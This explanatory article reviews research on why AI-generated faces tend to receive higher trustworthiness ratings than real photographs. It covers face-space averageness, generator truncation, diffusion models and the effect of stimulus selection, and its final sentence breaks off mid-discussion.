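# Why AI-Generated Faces Look Trustworthy, and What It Means for AI Avatars

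## What does it mean for a face to look trustworthy?

An AI-generated face is a picture of a person who does not exist. Image generators are trained on large collections of photographs, and the better ones now produce faces that most people cannot reliably tell from photographs of real people. Companies use these faces in advertisements, fraudsters use them to create false identities, and developers increasingly give conversational AI systems a face as well.

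Psychologists have shown people still pictures of real and AI-generated faces and asked how trustworthy each one looks. On average, people rate the generated faces slightly higher. Ivory and Nightingale note in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness* that faces from earlier generators scored lower than real ones, and that this reversed only with generators from the past decade or so.

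A face has high perceived trustworthiness if raters think it looks trustworthy. Their ratings measure an impression of the picture, not whether anyone would act on that impression or whether the person or system behind the face deserves trust.

### How researchers take the measurement

*Understanding the role of cultural learning in the emergence of first impressions* (Over and Cook, 2026) describes a typical study, in which volunteers see faces one at a time and judge each on some trait. For trustworthiness, the scale often runs from 1 (very untrustworthy) to 7 (very trustworthy), though six-point and nine-point scales are also used. Some experimenters show each face until the volunteer answers, while others show it for a fraction of a second. The faces may come from a standard database with even lighting and neutral expressions, from everyday photographs with varied poses and smiles, or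 from modelling software that can exaggerate particular features.

The experimenters then average each face's ratings. If four people give a face 3, 5, 5 and 6, its score is 4.75. The trust-rating gap is the mean score of a set of generated faces minus the mean score of the real faces in the same comparison.

Averaging gives stable scores even when the raters disagree a good deal. Researchers often report Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how well the average from one panel of raters would match the average from another panel like it. *The functional basis of face evaluation* (Oosterhof and Todorov, 2008) reports alphas above 0.90 for its trait ratings. A high alpha doesn't mean that individual raters agree closely, because alpha grows with the size of the panel. For k raters whose scores correlate with each other at r on average, it is roughly kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), so thirty raters who correlate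 at only 0.25 reach 0.91. Some of the disagreement is systematic. People tend to trust strangers who resemble themselves, for instance, so different raters favour different faces. Over and Cook think that research so far may have underestimated how much first impressions depend on the individual rater.

Sutherland and Young (2022), in *Understanding trait impressions from faces*, also point out that experimenters often leave the word "trustworthy" undefined, so raters may read it broadly, as something like friendly or approachable. When one team told its raters that the word meant honest, truthful and reliable, the ratings no longer correlated strongly with how warm the faces looked. Sutherland and Young add that people rate a particular image of a face. Two photographs of one person can differ in their ratings as much as photographs of two different people, because expression, head angle,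 lighting and camera all affect the impression. A generated face is also shown in a particular pose and light, so its rating depends on those as well as on the face.

People form an impression of trustworthiness very quickly. *First impressions* (Willis and Todorov, 2006) varied how long people saw an unfamiliar face before judging it on traits that included trustworthiness, competence and aggressiveness. Judgments after a tenth of a second correlated highly with those other people made with no time limit, and a longer look did not significantly improve the match. *Where do spontaneous first impressions of faces come from?* (Over and Cook, 2018) describes another experiment in which raters agreed with one another at better than chance after only 33 milliseconds. Some theorists have taken this speed as a sign that the response is inborn. Over and Cook reply that skilled readers recognize printed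 words just as automatically, even though reading is learned.

### Where the impression comes from

Much of a trustworthiness rating seems to reflect whether a face strikes the viewer as good or bad overall. The main evidence comes from Oosterhof and Todorov. They asked 55 people to describe faces in their own words, sorted more than 1,100 descriptions into a short list of traits, and had 327 other people rate the same expressionless faces on those traits and on dominance. They then ran a principal components analysis, which replaces many overlapping scores with a few independent axes. One axis accounted for 63 per cent of the variation. All the favourable traits fell towards one end and all the unfavourable traits towards the other, so they called it valence, psychologists' term for positive or negative feeling. Trustworthiness ratings correlated with this axis at 0.92, even when they were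 left out of the analysis that produced it. A second axis, dominance, accounted for another 18 per cent.

If that is right, a set of faces could score higher on the trust scale just because people like them better, without looking any more honest in particular. It is less certain how far the two-axis picture holds outside Western countries. In *To which world regions does the valence-dominance model of social perception apply?*, Jones and colleagues (2021) repeated the procedure with 11,570 participants in 41 countries. The original method of analysis gave much the same axes across regions, but they found much less agreement when they allowed the underlying factors to correlate with each other.

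Psychologists have a more specific explanation, called emotion overgeneralisation, in which people read a resting face as though it wore a faint expression. Someone with naturally low eyebrows looks a little angry, and so like someone to avoid, while someone whose mouth naturally curves upwards looks a little friendly. Oosterhof and Todorov tested this with a statistical model of head shape built from laser scans. They generated 300 expressionless faces at random, collected trustworthiness ratings for them, and worked out which change in face shape best raised or lowered the ratings. Then they exaggerated that change in new faces and asked nineteen volunteers to sort the faces by emotion. The volunteers called the unaltered faces neutral, the faces at the extreme untrustworthy end angry, and those well towards the trustworthy end happy, although the researchers had not put any emotion into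 the model.

The result is elegant, but the faces that people saw as angry lay eight standard deviations from the middle, far beyond anything in a real population. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that a much weaker version of the same cue affects how people judge ordinary faces. Some independent evidence supports this. Ordinary neutral faces that look slightly happy to one group of raters tend to look trustworthy to another, and people who have trouble recognising emotions also make unusual trust judgments.

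Over and Cook prefer a learning explanation, which they call trait inference mapping. In this account, a person who repeatedly meets a certain kind of face together with a certain kind of character comes to link the two, and a stranger with a similar face then triggers the link. A laboratory experiment supports the basic process. Volunteers saw unfamiliar faces for four and a half seconds each, paired with a good deed (giving a balloon to a child who had lost hers) or a bad one (stealing jewellery from relatives). When they later saw the faces without the stories, they rated those that had been paired with good deeds as more trustworthy. People also draw conclusions from glasses and facial tattoos, which are too recent for natural selection to have shaped any response to them.

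If faces carry little reliable information about character, personal experience should teach each of us different associations between faces and traits, yet raters agree to some extent. Over and Cook argue that films, picture books and propaganda provide the consistent patterns missing from personal experience. Film villains are far more likely than real criminals to be bald or scarred, and millions of children see the same villains.

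Testing people who have never seen films could help show whether we learn these impressions from them. Leslie Zebrowitz and colleagues did this in 2012 with the Tsimane', an isolated people of the Bolivian rainforest, but reviewers disagree about what the study showed. Sutherland and Young cite it as a remarkable case of agreement between the Tsimane' and Americans. Over and Cook, looking at ratings of white faces for warmth and dominance, stress that the Tsimane' raters showed little or no agreement among themselves. Infant studies are also disputed. Seven-month-olds turn preferentially towards faces that adults find trustworthy. This response may be inborn, but they could also have learned it by that age, since even newborns prefer the sound of their native language, which they must have learned.

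These accounts are compatible, and most researchers accept some mixture, but they have different implications for generated faces. If resting features work as faint expressions, people will trust generated faces that lean slightly towards a smile, probably in most countries. If viewers rely on learned links, their trust will depend on the faces and stories they grew up with, and a gap that appears among British or American raters may shrink or disappear elsewhere.

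### Looking trustworthy, being trusted, deserving trust

People often confuse trust with trustworthiness in everyday speech, but an experiment with money separates them well. *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?* (Jaeger, Oud et al., 2022) used a trust game, in which two players each start with 12 Swiss francs. The first player, the trustor, may send 10 francs to the second, the trustee. The experimenters triple this to 30 francs, and the trustee decides how much to give back. The trustor shows trust by sending the money, and the trustee is trustworthy if they return a fair share.

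Jaeger and colleagues photographed 31 trustees and recorded how much each would return. They then had 131 students play one round with each trustee, seeing only the photograph, and afterwards rate each face's trustworthiness from 1 to 7. Both students and trustees played for real money. The students' choices of whom to trust bore no relation to how the trustees behaved. In a follow-up, 266 students earned money for predicting the trustees' behaviour correctly, and their predictions failed too.

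Some earlier studies found slightly better results, with people picking out trustworthy partners about 55 per cent of the time. Jaeger and colleagues object that several of those studies reused the same set of photographs, and that some deliberately chose the pictures that earlier volunteers had judged most accurately. But their own study used 31 faces, which makes a weak connection hard to detect.

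*Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions* (Foo, Sutherland and colleagues, 2021) gives the best overall estimate of how accurate these impressions are, pooling the existing studies in two meta-analyses. Across faces, the correlation between looking trustworthy and being trustworthy was 0.14, so appearance accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in trustworthiness. Across perceivers, the correlation for accuracy was 0.27, which is above chance but still modest. Foo and colleagues judge accuracy at this level "unlikely to be of practical utility".

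People act on these impressions. On a peer-to-peer lending site, borrowers whose photographs looked more trustworthy were more likely to get their loans, and volunteers in laboratory economic games hand over different sums depending on the face they see. But ratings and decisions with something at stake are separate measurements, and a difference of a fraction of a point in ratings doesn't guarantee a difference in behaviour. *The Effect of Trustor Age and Trustee Age on Trustworthiness Judgments* likewise distinguishes self-reported trust from behavioural trust.

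A generated face does not belong to a real person, so its features cannot reveal anyone's honesty, even at a correlation of 0.14. Whether trust is deserved depends entirely on whoever put the face there or on the system that speaks through it, and either could have used a different face.

### Face space, and three words that sound alike

Many researchers suspect that generated faces look trustworthy because they are in some way ordinary. To make this idea precise, they use a model that the psychologist Tim Valentine published in 1991 and that *Face-space* (Valentine, Lewis and Hills, 2014) reviews. In this model, each face is a point in a space with many dimensions. The model does not specify the dimensions, but they might include the distance between the eyes, the width of the head, or something more general such as apparent age. Similar faces lie close together. The average of all the faces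 a person has encountered lies at the centre, where faces are most densely packed, and unusual faces lie further out. This explains why people recognise distinctive faces more easily, since those faces have few neighbours to confuse them with.

When face space has many dimensions, few faces lie near its centre, which a drawing on paper can't show. Suppose that faces vary independently on n dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 on each. A typical face's distance from the centre, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, is then about √n. With two dimensions that is about 1.4, and many faces fall close to the centre. With a hundred it is 10, and nearly every face lies between 8 and 12. The density of faces is still greatest at the centre, but the region around it has so little volume that it contains hardly any faces. A face there must be close to average on every dimension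 at once. Valentine and colleagues use the same point to explain why very attractive faces are rare even though blending many faces together produces an attractive one.

*Averageness* is how close a face's measured shape is to the mean of a reference set. Ivory and Nightingale used software to mark 478 points on each face, such as the corners of the eyes and the outline of the jaw. They centred, scaled and rotated the faces to remove differences in position, size and orientation. They then calculated the mean position of each point across a set of real faces, using eight separate means, one for each combination of gender and four racial groups. A face's averageness is its total distance from its own group's mean, with the sign reversed so that higher numbers mean more average faces. The measure covers only shape, not skin, hair or lighting.

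*Typicality* is how ordinary a face seems to viewers, so it has to be measured by asking people. Some experimenters ask how far a face departs from the faces one knows, others ask how easily one would spot it in a crowd, and the two questions do not always give the same result. Typicality ratings also do not always match a face's measured distance from the average face. Faerber, Kaufmann and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Familiarity for Representations in Norm-Based Face Space*, made "anti-faces" of eight male celebrities by reversing every departure from the average, so that a nose longer than average became shorter than average by the same amount. A face and its anti-face are therefore equally far from the average. The German volunteers rated the Austrian celebrities, whom they did not know, about as typical as their anti-faces. But they rated David Beckham, Leonardo DiCaprio and two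 other international stars as much less typical than their anti-faces. Eight celebrities is a small sample.

*Symmetry* is how closely the left and right halves of a face mirror each other. A symmetrical face can be far from average. A man whose eyes sit three standard deviations further apart than average, each the same distance from the midline, can have a perfectly symmetrical face that anyone would call unusual. A woman whose features are all average except for a nose that bends very slightly to the left is less symmetrical than he is but much closer to average. Oosterhof and Todorov's face model allowed only symmetrical shapes, yet it produced faces that ranged from babyish to menacing. Symmetry is easy to confuse with averageness because a blend of many faces comes out nearly symmetrical, as one person's leftward bend cancels another's rightward one.

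A face's position also depends on its direction from the centre. Two faces equally far out may lie in opposite directions, one towards a smile and the other towards a scowl, and raters are unlikely to judge them alike. *The Nonlinear and Gender-Related Relationships of Face Attractiveness and Typicality* found, for example, that trust ratings generally peaked near the average face, but that trustworthy faces were not always typical.

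### How a generator makes a face

Most research on trust ratings uses faces from StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two neural networks together, a generator that turns a list of random numbers into an image and a discriminator that estimates whether an image is a real photograph or came from the generator. Training alternates many times between adjusting the discriminator to improve its estimates and adjusting the generator so that the discriminator rates its images as more likely to be real. After training, the generator works without the discriminator and turns each new list of random numbers into a new face.

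The results are uneven. Some lists correspond to kinds of face that were common in the training photographs, and these come out well. Others correspond to rare kinds, on which the generator had little practice, and there one finds smeared ears or teeth that do not line up. Engineers have a remedy called truncation. StyleGAN2 first converts its random list into another list, w, that controls the look of the face, and one can calculate the average of w over many samples, m. Truncation replaces w with

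w′ = m + ψ(w − m)

where ψ is a number between 0 and 1. At ψ = 1 nothing changes. At ψ = 0.5 every face moves halfway towards the generator's own average, and at ψ = 0 the program makes the same face each time. Lower settings give cleaner pictures with less variety.

To train a diffusion model, engineers add random noise to a photograph in small steps until only static remains, and the network learns to undo each step. To make a new face, the model starts from static and removes a little noise at a time, usually guided by a written prompt, until a picture emerges. Ivory and Nightingale note that diffusion models often capture more of the variety in their training images than GANs do. Diffusion models have no exact counterpart to ψ, but many have a setting that ties the picture more closely to the prompt, and raising it also reduces variety. Whatever the setting, a short prompt such as "a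 portrait of a man" tends to produce a typical-looking man.

There are good reasons to expect generated faces to be closer to the centre of the human range than real ones. Generators do best on the kinds of face they saw most often in training, truncation is designed to pull GAN faces towards the centre, and researchers usually discard pictures with visible flaws, which probably removes some unusual faces too. The effect could be large. If a generator shrank every coordinate by 30 per cent in the hundred-dimensional example, its faces would lie about 7 units from the centre, where there are almost no real people.

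That would follow only if the generator's internal coordinates matched the dimensions along which human faces vary, and nothing in the training ensures this. The generator's average is also the average of its training photographs, including the poses and expressions people favour on camera, so it may differ from the average of the faces a viewer meets in daily life. Ivory and Nightingale found that both kinds of generated face were only slightly closer to the real averages than real faces were, and that the diffusion faces were about as average as the StyleGAN2 ones. Truncation therefore cannot be the whole explanation, since only the StyleGAN2 faces could have gone through it.

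## Are generated faces rated as more trustworthy than real ones?

The best-known evidence that generated faces look more trustworthy comes from a set of 800 pictures. Sophie Nightingale, a psychologist at Lancaster University, and Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, assembled it to test whether people could spot fake profile photographs. They had in mind a recent case in which a 17-year-old student invented a candidate for Congress before the 2020 US elections, gave him a face from a website that displays GAN portraits, and persuaded Twitter to verify the account.

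### The 2022 experiments

Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, matched each of 400 StyleGAN2 faces of varied age, race and gender with a real face. They used a neural network to convert each generated face to a list of numbers, then searched for photographs with similar numbers in Flickr-Faces-HQ, the large collection of Flickr portraits that StyleGAN2 was trained on. From the closest matches they picked one by hand, avoiding pictures with busy backgrounds or other people in them.

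In the first experiment, 315 paid participants looked at 128 of the faces, one at a time, and judged whether each was real. They were right 48.2 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Another 219 people were briefly taught to spot flaws in generated images and got feedback after every answer, but were still right only 59.0 per cent of the time. Nightingale told Scientific American that not every generated face passes for real, but a significant number do.

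People had failed to tell generated faces from real ones by conscious judgment, so Nightingale and Farid turned to trust. They reasoned in Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces say researchers* that if generated faces inspired less trust than real ones, the difference could help people tell them apart. They recruited 223 new raters on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and told them the study was about how trustworthy faces look. Each person rated 128 faces from 1 to 7 with no time limit, for about 36 ratings per face.

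*Synthetic Faces Are More Trustworthy Than Real Faces* (2022), a conference abstract, reports average trustworthiness ratings of 4.82 for generated faces and 4.48 for real ones. Nightingale said the team had expected the opposite, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the difference. Smiles alone cannot explain it either, because a larger share of the real faces were smiling.

### What a gap of 0.34 points means

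Nightingale and Farid describe the generated faces as 7.7 per cent more trustworthy. They divide the gap by the average rating for real faces, so the percentage depends on the number at which the scale starts. If people had given the same answers on a scale from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the averages would have been 3.82 and 3.48, and the generated faces would have been 9.8 per cent more trustworthy. It is more informative to compare the gap with the scale's six-point range. The gap is about 6 per cent of that range, equivalent to a rater giving one extra point to every third generated face.

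Most raters seem to have favored the generated faces. The t statistic for the comparison was 14.6, which is the average gap divided by its standard error. With 223 raters and an average gap of 0.34 points, the gaps of individual raters had a standard deviation of about 0.34 × √223 / 14.6, or 0.35 points. If those gaps followed a bell curve, roughly five in six raters scored the generated faces higher on average.

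A real face can still score higher than a generated one, because some faces in each set look far more trustworthy than others. If the average scores of single faces have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, which is plausible for a seven-point scale, a randomly chosen real face would score higher than a randomly chosen generated face about a third of the time.

How far the result generalises also depends on the number of faces. If s is the standard deviation among faces, the difference between the averages of two sets of n faces has a standard error of about s√(2/n). With s at 0.6, the standard error is 0.04 points for 400 faces per set, far smaller than the gap, and 0.35 points for six faces per set, as large as the gap. So another 400 StyleGAN2 faces, matched in the same way to other Flickr portraits, would very probably give a similar result. The calculation doesn't cover other generators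 or other kinds of photograph.

### Diffusion faces look less real and more trustworthy

Alexis McGuire, a doctoral student at Lancaster, worked with Nightingale, Farid and two others to extend the comparison to diffusion models. Their paper, *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy*, appeared in the *Journal of Vision* in 2026. They reused the 400 real and 400 StyleGAN2 faces from 2022 and, as Ivory and Nightingale describe, added 400 faces from Adobe Firefly, a commercial diffusion model. Each set had 50 faces for each combination of two genders and four racial groups.

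The main results are in Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*. In the first experiment, 169 people each classified 96 faces as real or generated and were right 58.4 per cent of the time. They found the faces generated by diffusion models less realistic than those generated by StyleGAN2. New participants then rated 96 faces for trustworthiness from 1 to 7. Real faces averaged 4.03, StyleGAN2 faces 4.36 and diffusion faces 4.70.

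The StyleGAN2 gap is 0.33 points, almost exactly what it was in 2022. This shows that the earlier result was not specific to one panel of raters. But the new raters saw the same 800 pictures, so anything odd about those pictures could have affected both results. A full replication would need new generated faces and new photographs as well as new raters.

The new raters scored the photographs 0.45 points lower than the 2022 raters had, and the StyleGAN2 faces 0.46 points lower, so the gap between the two barely changed. Using different raters, or including diffusion faces, lowered both ratings by more than the gap that the experimenters were trying to measure. Average ratings from different studies therefore cannot sensibly be compared, and a gap is meaningful only when the same people, or randomly assigned groups, rated both kinds of face.

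Raters scored the diffusion faces 0.67 points more trustworthy than the photographs, a gap of about 11 per cent of the scale's range and twice the StyleGAN2 gap. The diffusion faces may already be dated. *AI Synthesised Faces* (McGuire, Nightingale and Taylor, 2025) cites an August 2024 conference presentation for the team's finding that AI faces look more realistic and trustworthy than real ones. The pictures could well be from that year or earlier, and image generators have improved a great deal since.

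The diffusion faces do not fit the expectation that people trust a face more the more real it looks. McGuire calls this a paradox and suggests that different psychological mechanisms drive judgments of realism and of trustworthiness. That may be right, but the result could also come from the experiment's design, because different people made the two judgments and had different instructions. People deciding whether a face is real look for flaws, such as an odd ear or skin that is too smooth, while people rating trustworthiness have no reason to look for them and may respond mainly to the expression. Small signs of artificiality could then lower the Firefly faces' realism score without affecting their trust score.

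In preliminary results from the 2025 paper, people who had taken a lesson on spotting generated faces were right 62.0 per cent of the time, compared with 55.0 per cent for people who had not. Most of the improvement came from a greater willingness to answer "AI". Their ability to tell generated faces from real ones, which psychologists measure separately from this bias, did not improve significantly.

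Judgments of trustworthiness and realism are still related. *Attractiveness shapes beliefs about whether faces are real or AI-generated, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports an experiment in which every face was a genuine photograph but participants had to say which were fake. They labelled many of them fake, and their answers depended heavily on how attractive and trustworthy they found each face. The two judgments can influence each other within a set of photographs, even when one whole set of pictures looks both less real and more trustworthy than another because of something its pictures share.

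### Why older artificial faces scored lower

Until a few years ago, the evidence pointed the other way. *Associative Memory and Trustworthiness of Artificial Faces in Young and Older Adults* (Alberts and Castel, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which people rated artificial faces as less trustworthy than real ones. The psychologists who ran it, Balas and Pacella, suggested that viewers treat artificial faces as an out-group, much as they respond differently to faces of another race or age. Balas and Pacella had earlier found that artificial faces are also harder to remember.

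Alberts and Castel reused faces from a 2015 study by Balas and Pacella, who had made the artificial ones with FaceGen, a program that builds a three-dimensional head from a photograph. Each artificial face was therefore a version of a real person in the set. All the faces had neutral expressions and were cropped to remove everything around them. Ninety-six students and 96 older adults, aged 54 to 81, rated 36 faces from 0 to 10. Partway through, they learned that some of the people pictured had committed a scam, and then they rated the faces again.

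Over both rounds, the students rated the real faces 4.97 and the artificial ones 3.83. That 1.14-point gap is larger than the 0.69 points that faces lost, across both age groups, when participants learned that the person was a scammer. The older adults rated the real faces 5.39 and the artificial ones 5.14, which is not a reliable difference. Alberts and Castel connect this result with earlier work on the uncanny valley, the idea that nearly human figures unsettle people. Older adults in that work did not show the usual dip in liking for nearly human faces. Differences in recruitment may also have contributed, since the students took part for course credit and the older adults were paid volunteers from an online panel.

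These results do not contradict the StyleGAN2 findings, because FaceGen heads look computer-made and StyleGAN2 faces mostly do not. If people rate a face as less trustworthy because they notice it is artificial, that penalty should disappear when they don't notice. This would explain generated faces matching real ones in trustworthiness, but not exceeding them.

### Studies that found no gap

In *The effects of facial appearance on measures of generalized trust*, Robbins and Grigoryeva (2024) mainly study generalised trust, people's default expectation that strangers are trustworthy. Respondents see six faces and rate how far they would trust each person to keep a damaging secret, repay a loan of a thousand dollars, look after a loved one, and give advice about money. In September 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 5,001 US adults to one of five sets of six faces. Four sets were photographs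 from a standard database, including one set of faces that earlier raters had found especially trustworthy and one of faces they had found especially untrustworthy. The fifth set was six GAN faces from the website that the student had used for his fictional candidate.

The GAN faces drew roughly as much stated trust as the photographs, and only the untrustworthy-looking set scored clearly lower. Although more than five thousand people responded, this is only limited evidence against a gap. The photographs chosen for looking especially trustworthy scored no higher than the ordinary ones, so the questionnaire seems insensitive to differences among the more trustworthy-looking faces. Respondents had only four options, from no trust at all to complete trust. With only six faces, chance differences between the sets could also hide a gap of this size, however many people rated them. The questionnaire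 does improve on a simple rating of a face by covering particular things that one person might entrust to another.

Long, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures*, registering their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. They gave at least eight stock photographs of each of twelve people to Remini, an app that learns a person's appearance and makes new portraits of them. For each person, they chose one AI portrait and one professional photograph with a similar composition and expression. In December 2023, 817 US adults rated three portraits each, either all AI-made or all photographs. The trustworthiness score was the average of five ratings from 1 to 9, for how competent, trustworthy, honest, dependable and reliable the person seemed.

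The AI portraits scored 0.117 points higher on the nine-point scale, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (standard error 0.114, 95 per cent confidence interval about −0.11 to 0.34). A gap as large as Nightingale and Farid's, in proportion to the range of the scale, would be about 0.45 points. The experiment makes a gap of that size unlikely for these portraits, but a smaller one remains possible. The 0.117 figure is an average across all participants, half of whom read a caption crediting a photographer and half a caption saying that AI had made the picture. Among those who read the photographer's caption, who were closest to the unsuspecting raters in Nightingale and Farid's 2022 study, the AI portraits scored an estimated 0.10 points lower than the photographs, a difference also well within chance.

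People rated the AI portraits slightly higher for photographic quality, by 0.206 points on a seven-point scale, but the people in the portraits did not look more trustworthy to them, at least when the alternative was a professional photograph of the same person.

The gaps are easier to compare as shares of each scale's range:

| Study | Generated faces | Real faces | Gap | Share of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
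| Nightingale and Farid | StyleGAN2 | Flickr portraits | +0.34 | +5.7% |
| *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy* | StyleGAN2 | the same Flickr portraits | +0.33 | +5.5% |
| *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy* | Adobe Firefly | the same Flickr portraits | +0.67 | +11.2% |
| Long and colleagues | Remini | professional photographs of the same people | +0.12, not significant | +1.5% |
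| Alberts and Castel, students | FaceGen | photographs of the same people | −1.14 | −11.4% |
| Alberts and Castel, older adults | FaceGen | photographs of the same people | −0.25, not significant | −2.5% |

Every clear advantage for generated faces in the table comes from overlapping research teams comparing them with the same 400 Flickr portraits. The gap between those particular sets of pictures is well established, but there is much less evidence that people generally find generated faces more trustworthy than real ones.

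### Gender and race

Raters in Nightingale and Farid's 2022 study gave women's faces an average trust rating of 4.94 and men's 4.36. This 0.58-point difference is considerably larger than the gap between generated and real faces, but it cannot have produced that gap because the study matched the faces on gender. Without such matching, every extra ten percentage points of women among the generated faces would add about 0.06 to the gap.

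Race mattered much less. Black faces scored slightly higher than South Asian faces, and the raters made no other distinction between racial groups. These averages pool real and generated faces, so the gap between the two could be wider for some racial groups. There is reason to suspect this, because developers train generators disproportionately on white faces, and Miller, Steward and colleagues found in *AI Hyperrealism* that people judged white generated faces to be human more often than actual human faces. Ivory and Nightingale analysed the ratings of all 1,200 pictures from the 2026 study and found that the relation between averageness and trustworthiness varied with race, gender and whether the picture was real or generated. Together, these four factors accounted for only about 41 per cent of the variation in trust scores, so expression, styling and the raters' backgrounds could explain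 much of the rest. Raters tend to favour faces of their own race, so a panel with a different make-up might also rank the groups differently.

### How researchers choose the pictures

Researchers choose both sides of every comparison, and three of their choices could create a gap or widen it.

Studies differ in how they match real faces to generated ones. Nightingale and Farid's method should make a gap in trustworthiness ratings smaller, since it discards real faces that look nothing like the generated ones. But it can match only what a neural network's numerical description of each face captures. Such networks usually come from face recognition, where engineers train them to produce nearly the same numbers for any two photographs of one person, whatever the light or expression. A matched photograph can therefore show someone of the same age and build in much less flattering light. Since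 raters respond to the particular image as well as to the face, these remaining differences could matter a good deal.

Screening is another such choice. Ivory and Nightingale report that the pictures in the 2022 and 2026 sets were manually checked to remove obvious signs of artificiality. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) went further in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*. They started with 320 Stable Diffusion faces whose creator had already corrected skewed features by hand, then inspected them again for asymmetries and distortions. Pictures screened this way are not a fair sample of what a generator produces, but they are often what viewers see online, since few people would choose a profile picture with a distorted ear.

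Suppose again that the scores of single faces have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and that generated faces scored no higher than real ones before screening. To create a gap of 0.34 points, a researcher would have to discard the 35 per cent of generated faces that looked least trustworthy. But screeners look for flaws rather than untrustworthy expressions, and the two are probably only loosely correlated. If the correlation were 0.3, discarding the most flawed fifth of the faces would raise the average score by only about 0.06 points. Screening probably widens the gap a little, but it can hardly account for all of it.

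The choice of real photographs worries me more than either of these would if I were designing such a study.

The Flickr portraits are ordinary pictures that people posted of themselves and others. Adobe trained Firefly on its own stock photographs and openly licensed images, and stock photographs typically show models in good light. Some of the Firefly faces' 0.67-point advantage may therefore come from the difference between stock photographs and snapshots. Long and colleagues found no reliable gap between AI portraits and professional stock photographs, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because they also used a different generator and kept the person the same.

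Gauthier (2026), in *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent*, used poor-quality webcam photographs as the real faces and had ChatGPT-4o generate faces with a similar look. The study was about how well people detect generated faces, but the same approach would suit a trust experiment because it removes the polish that generated faces usually have.

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, show that how strongly people seem to prefer generated faces can depend on which images are compared, even with the same participants and the same pool of images. The study did not measure trust. Its 47 participants ranked faces in groups of four, each containing two photographs and two images from a diffusion model, but they believed that all four were AI-generated. The researchers then used the rankings to simulate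 a contest, scored with Elo ratings as in chess. When they entered the more attractive generated faces against the less attractive photographs, the generated faces led by 124 points, enough to win about two contests in three. When they entered the more attractive photographs against the less attractive generated faces, the photographs led by 12 points, which is nearly a tie. However, the difference in attractiveness was 34 points out of 100 in the first contest and only 10 in the second.

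The way experimenters present the pictures may also matter. In both Lancaster experiments, each rater saw real and generated faces mixed together, so an ordinary snapshot often followed a smoother, more regular face and may have looked less trustworthy by comparison. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) provides some evidence for such a contrast effect. In one of its experiments, people who had just seen AI-generated faces rated real job candidates 0.17 points lower on trustworthiness than other participants did. An effect that large would account for half of the 0.34-point gap, but the effect in a trust experiment is probably smaller, because the researchers had picked those AI faces for being unusually attractive. Both Long and colleagues and Robbins and Grigoryeva showed each participant only one kind of face, which rules out this sort of contrast, and neither team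 found a reliable gap.

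## Does averageness or typicality explain the higher ratings?

The usual explanation for the trust-rating gap combines two claims: generated faces lie closer to the middle of the human range than real faces do, and people find a face more trustworthy the closer it lies to the middle. Both claims could be true and still explain little, because the contribution of averageness to the gap is a product:

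contribution = (how much more average generated faces are) × (rating points gained per unit of averageness)

If either number is small, so is the result.

### Are generated faces closer to the average?

The best evidence that generated faces look ordinary comes from research on whether people can tell them from real ones. Nightingale and Farid's participants could not do so overall, but when Miller and colleagues split the same answers by the race of the face, they found that participants had called white generated faces human 69.5 per cent of the time and white real faces only 52.2 per cent. For all other faces the figures were 50.5 and 51.3 per cent. Miller and colleagues named the pattern for white faces hyperrealism. They suspected that it came from the training photographs, about 69 per cent of which show white people. Because StyleGAN2 was trained mostly on white faces, the white faces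 it generates might be especially close to the average.

They then showed the 200 white faces to 124 new participants, all white Americans, who called 65.9 per cent of the generated faces human and 51.1 per cent of the real ones. Four of the five faces they most often called human were generated, and four of the five they most often called generated were real. Participants who made more mistakes about generated faces tended to be more confident. Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces* reports a later experiment in which people with ordinary face-recognition skills also mistook generated faces for real ones more than half the time.

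To find out what misled people, Miller and colleagues recruited 610 more raters without telling them that any of the faces were generated. They excluded another 44 people who guessed that some were. Each rater judged either the men or the women on one of 14 attributes, so every face received about twenty ratings per attribute. One attribute was how much the face would stand out in a crowd, which measures typicality directly. According to their supplement, generated faces averaged 39.9 out of 100 and real faces 52.6, so the generated faces looked more typical. Raters also found them more familiar and less memorable.

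The standard deviation of these scores was 6.1 for generated faces and 7.6 for real ones, so the 12.7-point difference is about 1.8 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen real face would look more distinctive than a randomly chosen generated face about nine times in ten.

Typicality did not explain hyperrealism. Miller and colleagues compared the attributes that separated real faces from generated ones with the attributes that influenced participants' guesses. Distinctiveness helped distinguish real faces from generated ones, but participants made almost no use of it. They also took well-proportioned, familiar and forgettable faces to be human, although these qualities were more common in generated faces. A machine-learning program that received only the 14 average ratings for each face sorted the faces with 94 per cent accuracy, so people's impressions contained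 enough information to identify the generated faces, even though people used it wrongly.

Miller and colleagues did not collect trust ratings, but their result is still relevant to trust because these 200 pictures are a quarter of the set in which Nightingale and Farid found the gap.

*Too good to be true*, a 2026 paper by the psychologist James Dunn and colleagues, reports a measurement that does not depend on raters. They used neural networks trained to recognise people to place each picture in face space, and found that generated faces lay closer to the centre than real ones. They also tested how well 36 super-recognisers, people with exceptional memory for faces, and 89 motivated volunteers could tell generated faces from real ones. The super-recognisers were correct 57.3 per cent of the time and the volunteers 50.7 per cent, according to Dolan's *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated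 faces* (2026). Super-recognisers were more likely to call a face artificial if it lay near the centre. The volunteers did not do this and relied more on age, often assuming that older-looking faces were real.

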